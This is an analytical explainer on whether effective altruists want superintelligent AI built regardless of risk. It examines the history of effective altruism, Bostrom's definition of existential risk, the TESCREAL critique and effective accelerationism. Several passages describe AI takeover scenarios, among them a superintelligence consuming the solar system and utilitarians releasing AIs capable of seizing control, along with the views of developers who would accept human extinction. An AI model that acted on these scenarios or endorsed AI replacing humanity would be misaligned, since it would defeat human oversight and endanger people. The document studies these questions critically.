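# Do effective altruists want superintelligent AI built at all costs?

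## What effective altruism is and what the claim could mean

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophical and social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and try to do it through their donations and careers. It began in Oxford around 2009. Its main causes are global health and poverty, the welfare of farmed animals, and dangers to humanity's survival. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now gets the most attention of those dangers. Some critics accuse effective altruists of wanting superintelligent AI built whatever the danger, while others, including several senior US officials in 2026, accuse them of wanting to stop it.

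### From global poverty to AI

The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities they can find. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the idea as treating charity like a maths problem and asking which causes save the most lives per dollar. In the first year, 64 people joined and pledged a total of $21 million. In 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd launched 80,000 Hours, which applied the same thinking to choosing a career.

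The two groups needed a name for the shared legal body they wanted to set up so that they could hire staff. According to MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, seventeen people voted on 3 December 2011 and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". The founders did not expect the public to hear the name, but "effective altruism" caught on, especially after the philosopher Peter Singer used it in a 2013 TED talk.

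Part of the movement then shifted its focus from poverty to the far future. Effective altruists try to be impartial, counting the wellbeing of a stranger on another continent as much as a neighbour's. If distance in space makes no moral difference, distance in time may not either. Far more people could live in the future than are alive now, so anything that affects all of them matters enormously. This reasoning led to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought it to a general audience.

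The effective altruist case for focusing on AI relies on further premises. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers could plausibly build human-level AI this century, that human intelligence is far below the maximum possible, and that the step from human to superhuman ability could be rapid. Anyone who accepts these premises will think that how this transition goes could decide between "human extinction and a utopian future". The essay recommends steering the transition, and none of its premises implies that the transition should come sooner.

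Some people changed what they work on for reasons like these. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, spent much of his career helping poor people cheaply and reliably, then turned to AI because he thought the stakes were higher.

Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* disputes this history. It argues that AI was the movement's real concern from the start, and that its leaders emphasized poverty in public because newcomers found it easier to accept. The article relies on the work of Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp who distinguishes a "public-facing" EA from a "core" one. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, also questions the familiar story that the movement shifted from poverty to longtermism.

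The critics are right that the interest in AI is old. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's survival, opened in 2005, and the Singularity Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, is older. Members of both groups mixed with the Oxford donors early on. An early version of the phrase appeared in January 2003, when a contributor to an online wiki wrote a page headed "EffectiveAltruism". The page described work on the singularity (the expected moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence) as the most effectively altruistic work a person could do. However, that contributor had no part in the 2011 vote.

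The movement's spending is harder to reconcile with the theory that its poverty work is a front for AI. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP in November 2026 that AI safety gets the most emphasis at present, but that global health and development has received much more money for many years (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Robinson has an interest in saying so, but a movement that used poverty only to recruit would have little reason to keep spending most of its money there. More likely, some members were concerned about AI early on, and that concern grew until it became the movement's main emphasis.

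### Superintelligence, alignment and existential risk

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every field of thought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, gave the word its current sense in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A program that beats every human only at chess or proving theorems does not qualify, because a superintelligence must be better at nearly everything, including planning, persuasion and scientific research. Several forecasting groups now see a substantial chance of such a system arriving before 2030.

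Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend, or aims that are good. These can differ, since a system that faithfully obeyed a dictator would pursue the aims he intended but not good ones. A system that fails to pursue the intended aims can also be deadly. In an early example from Bostrom, still typical of those used today, people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine could do this without malice, because its makers gave it a goal that left out everything else they cared about.

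The illustration comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), the paper that introduced the term "existential risk". It defines an existential risk as "one where an adverse outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating ...", and that wording matters a good deal for the dispute over EA. The first half, which most people know, covers extinction. The second half covers futures in which nobody dies early but humanity never becomes what it could have been.

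Bostrom called one class of these futures "crunches", in which human life goes on in some form but humankind is permanently prevented from developing beyond its present condition. One example is a world government, perhaps run by a religious or ecological movement, that stops technological progress and has the surveillance to keep it stopped. Another is "technological arrest", where the engineering turns out to be too hard. *Existential Risk*, a 2013 restatement, changed the second half of the definition to the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for "desirable future development" and made permanent stagnation one of four named classes.

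So by the definition that the field still uses, a world that never builds superintelligence could count as an existential catastrophe, and a critic who finds this alarming has read the text correctly. But in the same paper, Bostrom judged a crunch much less probable than a sudden extinction and advised readers not to let it dominate their thinking, at least while technology kept advancing. He also ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth, roughly by probability, among the ways intelligent life could end suddenly.

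The word "permanently" also matters, because a halt of ten or a hundred years does not permanently curtail anything if people can later lift it.

### Four readings of the claim

The claim that effective altruists want superintelligent AI built at all costs can mean at least four things, and a person may accept one while rejecting another.

1. Superintelligence would be good to have eventually.
2. Never building it would be a catastrophe.
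3. Humanity should build it soon, even at a high risk of disaster.
4. No cost could outweigh building it.

Only reading 4 literally means "at all costs". Someone who held it would be committed to building superintelligence even if doing so were certain to kill everyone alive.

Reading 1 doesn't specify when superintelligent AI should be built, so people who want a ban today can hold it. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that such AI could speed up cures for cancer, heart disease and ageing. But it rejects the inference that humanity must gamble now, calling "now or never" a false dichotomy. On this view, racing to build the AI would forfeit its benefits.

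Reading 2 is stronger than reading 1, because going without a good thing is not always a catastrophe. Reading 2 follows from Bostrom's definition only with the added premise that humanity cannot realise most of its potential without superintelligence. Many longtermists find that premise plausible, but the definition does not imply it.

Public argument most often skips the difference between readings 2 and 3. Reading 2 compares building superintelligence at some point with never building it, while reading 3 compares building it soon with building it later and more safely. Someone who counts "never" as a disaster may still be willing to wait a very long time. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* quotes Bostrom's own estimate that, from a utilitarian standpoint, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

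In 2002, Bostrom described an argument that leads from reading 2 to reading 3. If part of what makes a future desirable is that people alive today get to enjoy it, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a disaster, because nearly all of them would have died by then. Bostrom called that "if" loaded and declined to settle it. Much of the disagreement about speed depends on whether people accept that premise.

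Published accusations are often of reading 3. In the summary of *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks wrote that utilitarians at AI companies who imagine a cosmos of blissful machines "might risk human extinction to achieve it". This accuses them of being too willing to gamble, which evidence for reading 1 or 2 does not establish. "High risk" also covers a wide range. Someone who would accept a 5 per cent chance of extinction and someone who would accept 50 per cent both hold something like reading 3, though most people would think very differently of them. Unlike someone who holds reading 4, both would stop at some level of risk.

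AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) shows how easily the readings can be confused. It describes an optimistic picture of AI spread by "proponents of unconstrained AI development" and illustrates it with a sentence by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two writers from the movement. But the sentence describes a "tempting plan" whose first step is to make sure that superintelligent AI is aligned. That is a demanding constraint, since Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the field did not yet have a plan for meeting it.

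### Whose views count

No one speaks for effective altruism as a whole. eNCA reports that it has no leader and that the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it. One participant at the movement's New York conference in October 2026 called it "values-based" and not "identity-based", and said people can interpret the values differently. A critic can therefore easily find an effective altruist who holds almost any view about AI, and a defender can easily reply that this person doesn't represent the movement.

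A fair test therefore has to distinguish three groups. The first is people who call themselves effective altruists. The second is people whom EA organisations fund or employ. A grant or salary shows that an EA organisation valued someone's work, but doesn't show what that person believes. The third is associates, who don't call themselves effective altruists but have friends or former colleagues in the movement or share some of its ideas.

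Matthew Barnett belongs in the first group, whose members can disagree about AI. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he disagrees with most of the community about whether to speed AI up or slow it down, but still calls himself an effective altruist because he shares the movement's principles, such as using evidence and ranking problems by their scale. He also complains that slowing AI has become close to a "sacred" value for the others. A quotation from Barnett in favour of speed is therefore evidence that a self-described effective altruist can want faster AI, though by his own account most do not.

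Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is hard to classify. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the company "basically an EA organization" and counts Amodei among the very first effective altruists. eNCA also describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days, but reports that he now distances himself from it. Under the rule, he is an associate. Karnofsky, who works at the same company and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, remains a leading advocate of EA and falls in the first group. The label therefore has to be applied to each person rather than inferred from their employer.

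Self-description can mislead, because people drop a label when it becomes a liability. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the prominent EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in 2022, and a court later convicted him of fraud. After that and the attacks from Washington, anyone running a large company had reasons to avoid the label, whatever they believed, so it would be wrong to leave associates out. Their conduct is evidence about where the movement's ideas and people have led, but weaker evidence about what its members want.

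The same caution applies when EA is grouped with other ideologies. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group it with six others under the acronym TESCREAL and argue that together they drive the effort to build superhuman AI. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* objects that Torres treats everyone who believes one of these ideas as believing all the rest.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement with a confusingly similar name that does come close to the slogan. It calls for the fastest possible technological progress, above all in AI. It appeared online in mid-2022 among a few pseudonymous Twitter users. In December 2023, *Forbes* identified the best known of them, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer. The founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), starts from the thermodynamic claim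 that life arose because matter tends to rearrange itself to extract energy from its surroundings. From this the movement derives its aim of a civilisation that grows and uses ever more energy, with AI as the means. Its supporters generally treat the risk of extinction from AI as negligible and trust competing systems in a free market more than any regulator.

The name "effective accelerationism" is a play on effective altruism. *Business Insider*, quoted in Language Log's *Effective X*, calls it a "riff." The joke was hostile from the beginning. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online audio discussion, Beff recalls that when the founders met, "We started ripping on EAs and AI safety," and that they bonded over it. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists AI safety and effective altruism among the movement's chief adversaries.

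According to Molly White's *Effective obfuscation* in Citation Needed, people outside Silicon Valley began to hear of effective altruism as Bankman-Fried rose and fell. Effective accelerationism began to enter the mainstream later, after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Torres, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, summarises the press's account of the two movements, in which effective altruists wanted to slow progress toward human-level AI and accelerationists wanted to move as fast as possible. Some critics deliberately group the two together. White distinguishes between them but calls both a thin philosophical veneer on the technology industry's usual impulses.

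Clear cases of someone confusing effective altruism with effective accelerationism in print are harder to find than you might expect from the similar names. The closest is the first reader comment on Mindplex's *At All Costs*, an article about effective accelerationism, as its full headline makes clear. The comment begins by explaining "the rub with effective altruism", though the reader may have intended the comparison. The headline is more informative, because it applies the words "at all costs" to the accelerationists.

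## The critics who say effective altruists drive the race to superintelligence

Torres and Gebru, who coined the acronym TESCREAL, think the quarrel between effective altruists and accelerationists hides how much the two sides agree. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres as saying that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical." In both visions, superhuman machines help people spread through space and become more than human.

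Torres and Gebru claim that EA ideas, money and people helped start the companies now racing to build superintelligence. They also claim that people in the movement want superintelligence, or that their own definition of catastrophe commits them to wanting it. The first claim is about history and the second is about belief, so they need different evidence. Effective altruists could have helped start the companies and all regret the race, or they could want superintelligence without ever having given a lab money.

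### Money, people and the start of the race

In WIRED's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru argues that effective altruists helped set off a race to build ever larger language models. The essay appeared on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. By her account, Google had fired her and her colleague Margaret Mitchell over a paper that warned of this race.

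Her argument begins with effective altruists' fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, would exterminate humanity. They concluded that preventing this was the world's most pressing problem. Rich donors who shared the fear funded work on "beneficial" AGI, including attempts to build it. Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others committed $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015. Five years later OpenAI released GPT-3, and other companies hurried to build larger models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, had by then raised $704 million, mostly from the EA donors Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried.

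Gebru also describes how the movement recruited people into AI safety work. 80,000 Hours listed technical AI safety research and AI governance as its top two careers. EA groups taught AI safety courses at universities such as Stanford. A workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, advertised $100,000 in best-paper awards with sponsorship from Bankman-Fried's charity. Gebru had not seen prizes that large in any academic discipline.

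The evidence of effective altruist involvement is good for Anthropic, whose early investors were prominent funders of the movement. It is weaker for OpenAI. Gebru notes that Thiel and Musk spoke at EA conferences in 2013 and 2015, and that Musk called longtermism a "close match for my philosophy", but that makes them associates at most. She also gives examples of companies outside the movement that kept the race going. One is Meta, which came to AI from social media and advertising and built a language model. Another is Stability AI, a startup that called safety restrictions on image generators "paternalistic". OpenAI later dropped a restriction on sharing realistic faces. Effective altruists may have helped start a race that would have continued without them.

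Gebru writes that the race came about "ironically in the name of 'AI safety'", so she concedes that the stated purpose was different, and she does not say that effective altruists wanted a race. She also reports that they think AGI is "likely inevitable" and therefore try to make it beneficial. People can expect something to happen whatever they do, and try to make it go less badly, without wanting it. Gebru never uses the phrase "at all costs" in the essay, and the belief she attributes to effective altruists is weaker than reading 2 and far from reading 4.

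Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist*, a hostile response to a talk by Gebru, accuses her of portraying men who had spent their careers warning about AGI as "obsessed with building it". The complaint is fair for people who only warned, such as Bostrom, but it doesn't work as a general defence. The founders of Anthropic warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic and then set up a company to build it.

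Torres (2026) makes a much stronger historical claim in *The Media Is Failing Us*, writing that every major company in the race "directly emerged" from the TESCREAL movement and that their founders were pursuing a techno-utopian vision, not profit. Torres adds that profit has become a significant motive since the release of ChatGPT. Meta is an exception to the claim about every company. The claim also covers all seven TESCREAL ideologies, and effective altruism is only one of them and among the youngest. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten superhuman AI, and only later came to see it as a mortal danger. DeepMind was founded in 2010, the year before a vote by seventeen people in Oxford gave effective altruism its name.

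Some of Torres's own evidence points to those older ideas. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, discusses a *New York Times* profile in which Dario Amodei enthuses to a friend in 2007 about *The Singularity Is Near*, a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. MacAskill and Ord did not found Giving What We Can until 2009, so Amodei's excitement about superhuman AI cannot have come from effective altruism. Torres can reply that Kurzweil and the effective altruists belong to one tradition. In that case the historical claim is true of the tradition, but critics usually name only effective altruism, and they still need to show how much that movement contributed.

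Some people who want AI stopped make a weaker charge. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the AI industry to stop it and too willing to let machines inherit the future, and wants "humanists" to lead instead. Effective altruists could be badly placed to stop the race without having started it.

### Torres's argument, step by step

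Torres bases the claim about belief partly on experience. Torres was an active member of the TESCREAL movement from 2009 to 2019, says that a 2023 survey ranked Torres sixth among contributors to the literature on existential risk, and presents the worldview as one they used to hold. Torres is therefore a better witness than most critics to what people in these circles say to one another.

The fullest statement of the argument is in Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, published in September. It runs roughly as follows.

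1. The hoped-for future needs advanced technology. Before people can become a new "posthuman" species, settle the universe and run simulations full of trillions of people on planet-sized computers, somebody has to develop genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Torres counts superintelligence as part of robotics.
2. The same technologies could destroy humanity, through malice or by accident.
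3. The most obvious response is to ban them, which is roughly what the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in 2000. But if nobody ever develops them, there is no utopia, and Torres says that Bostrom and Yudkowsky find this "completely unacceptable".
4. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for any event that would prevent the utopia. Failing to develop the technologies would therefore be an existential catastrophe in its own right.
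5. Superintelligence matters more than the other technologies, because it could design everything else that the utopia requires and because it is also the greatest danger.
6. AI safety is the field that grew up around this problem. Its central task, alignment, is to ensure that superintelligence does not cause an existential catastrophe. Since an existential catastrophe is any outcome without the utopia, "alignment" is another way of saying that the superintelligence brings the utopia about.

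In Tribune's *The Curious Sci Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres explains the first half of step 5. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to transcend the human species, saw that they could leave re-engineering humanity to a superintelligent machine, "because everything for transhumanists is an engineering problem." Torres also cites Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for the idea that whoever solves intelligence can solve everything else.

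Torres says that the ultimate aim of AI safety, "as traditionally conceived", is to reach superintelligence and survive long enough to enjoy the result. If Torres is right, a newcomer who assumes that the field exists to protect humanity from superintelligence misunderstands its purpose. Torres calls the aim "broadly pro-extinctionist" because the posthumans who enjoyed the result would replace our biological species.

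Torres qualifies the argument in several ways, including with the phrase "as traditionally conceived." The argument is about the people who founded the field and the reasons they gave, and a researcher who joined last year to stop chatbots from lying may share none of those reasons. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres also grants that many in the movement reject handing the world to machines and want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves.

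### Where the steps hold and where they slip

Step 3 is accurate about some influential people. Yudkowsky has written of a "glorious transhumanist future", and Torres is right that Yudkowsky regards losing it as a disaster. The best evidence about Bostrom is a 2023 interview with the website UnHerd, in which he said it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI, since all the paths to really great futures lead through superintelligence. In the same answer, he said the transition would carry major risks and people would have to be extremely careful to get it right. Torres paraphrases the first part of this answer in step 5, but the call for care that follows it distinguishes Bostrom from someone who would build superintelligence whatever the danger.

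Step 4 uses a narrower definition than Bostrom's, which does not mention utopia or digital people. Torres has some grounds for reading them into it. In an interview with Mindplex, Torres says that Bostrom's 2002 paper is about the transition from a human to a posthuman civilisation, and that "potential" there chiefly means the potential to become posthuman. In context, the paper supports this reading. But the term has since spread to people who have never read the paper, and someone who thinks the best future is a healthy, peaceful Earth with ordinary humans on it can use Bostrom's wording and conclude that superintelligence isn't needed.

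Step 6 mistakenly replaces the requirement that a machine not destroy humanity's potential with the much stronger requirement that it fulfil that potential. A superintelligence could cure some diseases, obey instructions to shut down and otherwise leave people to decide their own future. It would meet the first requirement, because it caused no existential catastrophe, but not the second, because it brought about no utopia. Torres's substitution works only if every future without utopia counts as a catastrophe *that the machine caused*.

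A weaker version of the conclusion still holds. Many of the founders of AI safety did hope to reach a good superintelligence eventually, and they studied alignment partly to get there. That is reading 1, and for Bostrom and probably Yudkowsky it is also reading 2. Many members of the movement would accept this description but object to the label "pro-extinctionist".

But those founders did not all conclude that anyone should build superintelligence now. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. It says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction", and it calls for an aggressive policy response to prevent this. So Yudkowsky, whom Torres credits with a pivotal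 role in creating AI safety, now wants governments to stop the technology that AI safety supposedly exists to deliver. Torres could reply that Yudkowsky still wants superintelligence one day, which is true, but that doesn't mean he wants anyone to build it now.

### From "never" to "now"

Torres's six steps are about *never* developing the technology (italics in the original). Taken at face value, they support reading 2. The argument needs another premise to support reading 3, that humanity should build superintelligence soon even at a high risk of disaster, because the definition in step 4 also counts against haste. A superintelligence that killed everyone would prevent the utopia just as surely as a permanent ban would. Torres also says that if "we get it wrong", the future these people hope for is gone for good.

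Suppose someone cares only about whether the great future eventually arrives. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence turns out well if companies build it now, and *q* the chance that it does if they build it after a delay. Let *r* be the chance that the delay becomes permanent or that some other catastrophe comes first. Waiting is better whenever (1 − *r*) × *q* is greater than *p*. With invented values of 50 per cent for *p* and 90 per cent for *q*, waiting is better unless *r* is above about 44 per cent. To prefer speed, a person who holds reading 2 would have to believe either that delay would do little to make the technology safer or that delay would itself be very dangerous.

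Bostrom once believed something like the second. In a 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced AI, he concluded that humanity would minimise the overall risk by building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible." He expected nanotechnology to be extremely dangerous, and thought that superintelligence could help people handle it safely if it came first. Otherwise, people would have to survive both without help. This is better evidence for the critics than most of what they quote, since it shows a founder of the field recommending speed. But his recommendation depended on his forecast about nanotechnology, and someone who rejects that forecast has no reason to hurry. Bostrom also recommended speed to lower the total risk, whereas reading 3 accepts a high risk for the sake of the prize.

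Believing that nobody can stop the technology can also turn a person's fear into enthusiasm, as it did for Torres. In the November article, Torres recalls reading Kurzweil around 2006 and being appalled that he gave a planet at our stage only a "better than even chance" of surviving. At first Torres thought that maybe humanity shouldn't develop such technologies. Over time, Kurzweil's book convinced Torres that science and technology were unstoppable and that superintelligence was inevitable. Torres then embraced superintelligence, and ten years later became a research assistant on Kurzweil's sequel.

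By this account, fatalism changed Torres's mind, and the definition of existential risk played no part. That fits Gebru's report that effective altruists think AGI is "likely inevitable", and it suggests that critics could make their strongest case by challenging that belief. People at the labs who believe that somebody will build superintelligence regardless can take part in the race while sincerely wishing there were no race. Torres now rejects the belief that it is inevitable, as must anyone who wants governments to halt AI development, including Yudkowsky.

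People at the labs sometimes express a plainer enthusiasm. Torres reproduces a February 2026 post by roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who wrote that "we all mostly believe machine intelligence is awesome" and that it could bring a golden age "despite the downside risks". This is closer to reading 3 than anything Torres quotes from Bostrom or Yudkowsky. But the "we" has no obvious connection with effective altruism, so the post is better evidence about the culture of AI companies than about the movement.

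### Whether the acronym describes one group

Much of the argument depends on treating seven ideologies as one movement. Torres explained how they came to be grouped together in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru. When the two began writing a paper together, they found that many of the same people belonged under several labels. Bostrom, for example, helped found longtermism and had close ties to the rationalists (a community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve human reasoning). His Oxford institute also shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Listing every label for each person became unmanageable, so Torres and Gebru made an acronym for the seven ideologies.

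In their 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres trace the ideals behind AGI to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which was the part of the paper that interested Gebru most. They argue that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive among the people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to evade accountability. They also make a separate engineering argument. Jaiswal (2025) reports in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that Gebru and Torres think nobody can make a system safe if its uses are undefined. Engineers can test a bridge or a translation program against the job it has to do, but AGI is supposed to do every job. By this argument, "safe AGI" is a contradiction, and effective altruists who pay for research into it are helping to make an unsafe project respectable.

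This complaint differs from the one in Torres's six steps. It doesn't depend on a theory about what effective altruists secretly want, and it would apply even if they wanted AGI only in the distant future. It also explains why Gebru, who in 2022 dismissed the AGI apocalypse as "hypothetical", objects so strongly to people who are trying to prevent one. She would prefer that money go to systems with a definite purpose, such as the language technology that Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, built to revitalise te reo Māori, with a licence under which Māori benefit first from their data.

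The paper says that the ideologies drive the race to AGI, even though not everyone who works on AGI subscribes to them. Some of the evidence it quotes is milder than this thesis. For example, the team behind LessWrong, the rationalists' main website, says that its members are mostly motivated by "trying to cause powerful AI outcomes to be good," in a quotation reproduced by Globaia, an online guide to the paper. That shows a preoccupation with powerful AI, but it is equally consistent with wanting to build it, wanting to delay it and thinking that it will arrive anyway.

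Ozy Brennan's reply in Asterisk concedes more than Torres's other opponents. Brennan agrees that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely state: that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that minds descended from ours can and should spread to the stars. Brennan writes that a medieval peasant would notice at once how much Republicans and Democrats have in common, and would need the term "liberal democracy" to understand American politics. An outsider in Silicon Valley may need a similar term.

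But nobody could use the term "liberal democracy" to predict how a given American will vote, and Brennan thinks Torres tries to use "TESCREAL" for that kind of prediction. Brennan gives the example of Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Torres and Gebru place in the bundle. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects the alternative to kill everyone. Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history, and that people who delay it are responsible for deaths among the sick and hungry. If the bundle includes both men, nobody can infer from a person's membership whether they want superintelligence built quickly, or what they would sacrifice for it.

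Torres had anticipated the point in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which explains the split between AI "boosters" and "doomers" by their common origins. Torres's view is compatible with Brennan's, because Torres is describing the future that Yudkowsky and Andreessen hope for, while Brennan is describing the risks they would accept to get there. The phrase "at all costs" is about the risks, so Brennan's example is decisive on that question.

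*Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post by an effective altruist, objects that the writer and most other effective altruists the writer knows couldn't explain about half of the seven ideologies. People can hold a view without knowing its name, as Brennan's peasant illustrates, so the objection is weaker than it sounds. But it does suggest that the older, stranger parts of the bundle play no conscious role for many effective altruists.

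Torres has since narrowed the claim. In an FAQ on the acronym, published around the same time as Brennan's article, Torres denies ever saying that everyone who identifies with one of the letters belongs to the whole, and excludes effective altruists who work only on global poverty or animal welfare and don't care about AGI or longtermism. Torres has also written that in Silicon Valley "effective altruism" simply means longtermism. Together, these statements limit the claim to the movement's longtermist wing, especially the part of it near the AI companies. That is far more defensible than a claim about effective altruists in general, though headlines such as *Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* do not make the distinction.

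Longtermism may also be effective altruism's own addition to the older ideas. The Mindplex interviewer, who had edited a transhumanist magazine, remembered hearing a lot about life extension between 2007 and 2010 but nothing about sacrificing almost everybody alive to imaginary future people. Torres said this sounded right. The transhumanists of that period wanted a posthuman future for themselves, and longtermists turned creating it into a moral duty to trillions of others.

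### What is off the table

The claim in Torres's writing that is closest to "at all costs" rests on that duty. In a passage that Brennan quotes, Torres says this line of reasoning "straightforwardly implies" that longtermists should do everything they can to make sure future people exist, even if this means neglecting or harming people today. Torres then asks, if the end is paradise and ends can justify means, "what exactly is off the table" for protecting it. The rhetorical question comes close to reading 4. But Torres thinks longtermists would do anything to protect the future paradise, and superintelligence is only a means to it. By the same reasoning, longtermists who came to believe that superintelligence would destroy the paradise would do anything to stop superintelligence.

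Brennan answers that people in the movement do not act on every conclusion of their thought experiments. They talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to act on an argument once it implies doing something monstrous, because an error in the argument is more likely than a duty to commit genocide. Brennan admits that nobody has a principled rule for when to get off. 80,000 Hours has consistently advised against harmful jobs, and large EA funders divide their money between people alive now and people in the future.

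This is reassuring about most members, but not all. As Torres points out, MacAskill had written that it could be right to work for "immoral organizations" to donate the salary, and had persuaded Bankman-Fried to take a lucrative job for that reason. The movement condemned Bankman-Fried's later fraud, and Brennan argues that every large movement contains people who do evil things. Still, someone the movement had admired did great harm after setting out to get rich for charity, so Torres's worry about ends and means rests on more than thought experiments.

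On AI, though, the most extreme measures anyone in this dispute has proposed are meant to prevent superintelligence. Yudkowsky supports an international treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that violate it by developing advanced AI, even if they have nuclear weapons. Torres has attacked him for this, arguing that it risks nuclear war. The criticism may well be right, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Yudkowsky would accept any consequences to have the technology built. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, and Brennan replies that no government could enforce one without some threat of force. Torres and Yudkowsky's remaining disagreement is over how long a ban should last. Torres is prepared to make it permanent, while Yudkowsky still hopes for a transhumanist future after it ends.

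## The critics who say utilitarians would trade humanity for happy machines

Torres criticises AI safety from outside the field, but Dan Hendrycks, who makes a related accusation, works in it and runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. According to a profile in Time, he thinks an international AI arms race would have an 80 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe that could kill most or all of humanity. In *Suicidal Compassion*, published on 9 September 2026, he argues that many people at AI companies hold or lean towards a moral theory that could lead them to accept human extinction.

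The theory is total utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one that leads to the most total wellbeing. That total is the good experiences of all sentient beings minus the bad ones, regardless of whose they are. To show how far this impartiality can go, Hendrycks cites Peter Singer's admiration for Paul Farmer, a physician who considered it a "failure of empathy" that he loved his own daughter more than other children.

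If AIs can have experiences, the same impartiality applies to them. Hendrycks thinks they might get more pleasure than people do from each watt of power, and might exist in far greater numbers. They would then resemble the "utility monster", an imaginary creature from an old objection to utilitarianism. It turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that utilitarianism would require giving it everything. In a paper on digital minds, Bostrom and the philosopher Carl Shulman used a friendlier name for such beings, "super-beneficiaries". They wrote that a world full of them would hold much more wellbeing in the long run than "life as we know it".

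Bostrom and Shulman described a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans the remaining 0.01 per cent. They did not propose getting rid of people. Hendrycks objects that the compromise leaves humans in "a terrarium", and that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs. But under this split, removing humanity would free only one ten-thousandth of the resources, and anyone with slight doubts about utilitarianism should be happy to give that up.

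Hendrycks's better reply is that nobody can control the future so precisely. Suppose the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge of everything. Utilitarians who think AIs would make better decisions might see this as "lock-in" that deprives the future of most of the wellbeing it could hold. Some might then release AIs capable of taking control. They could do this without wanting extinction if they thought the risk of it was worth taking.

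### How common the view is

Hendrycks takes his numbers from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley. Critch estimates that about 10 per cent of people who work in AI would accept human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally better than we are. He thinks about another 5 per cent accept it because they expect AIs to be fitter to survive.

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a 2024 post addressed mainly to effective altruists, Critch guessed that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, felt okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this on his impressions from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, who were not a random sample. Even 1 per cent would be alarming in this industry, and Critch says that many who held this view told him so directly. But his estimate covers AI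 professionals in general, so it doesn't show how many effective altruists agree. It also covers every motive, and the six he listed include misanthropy, selfishness, romantic attachment to AI and the feeling that AIs are humanity's children, but not utilitarianism by name.

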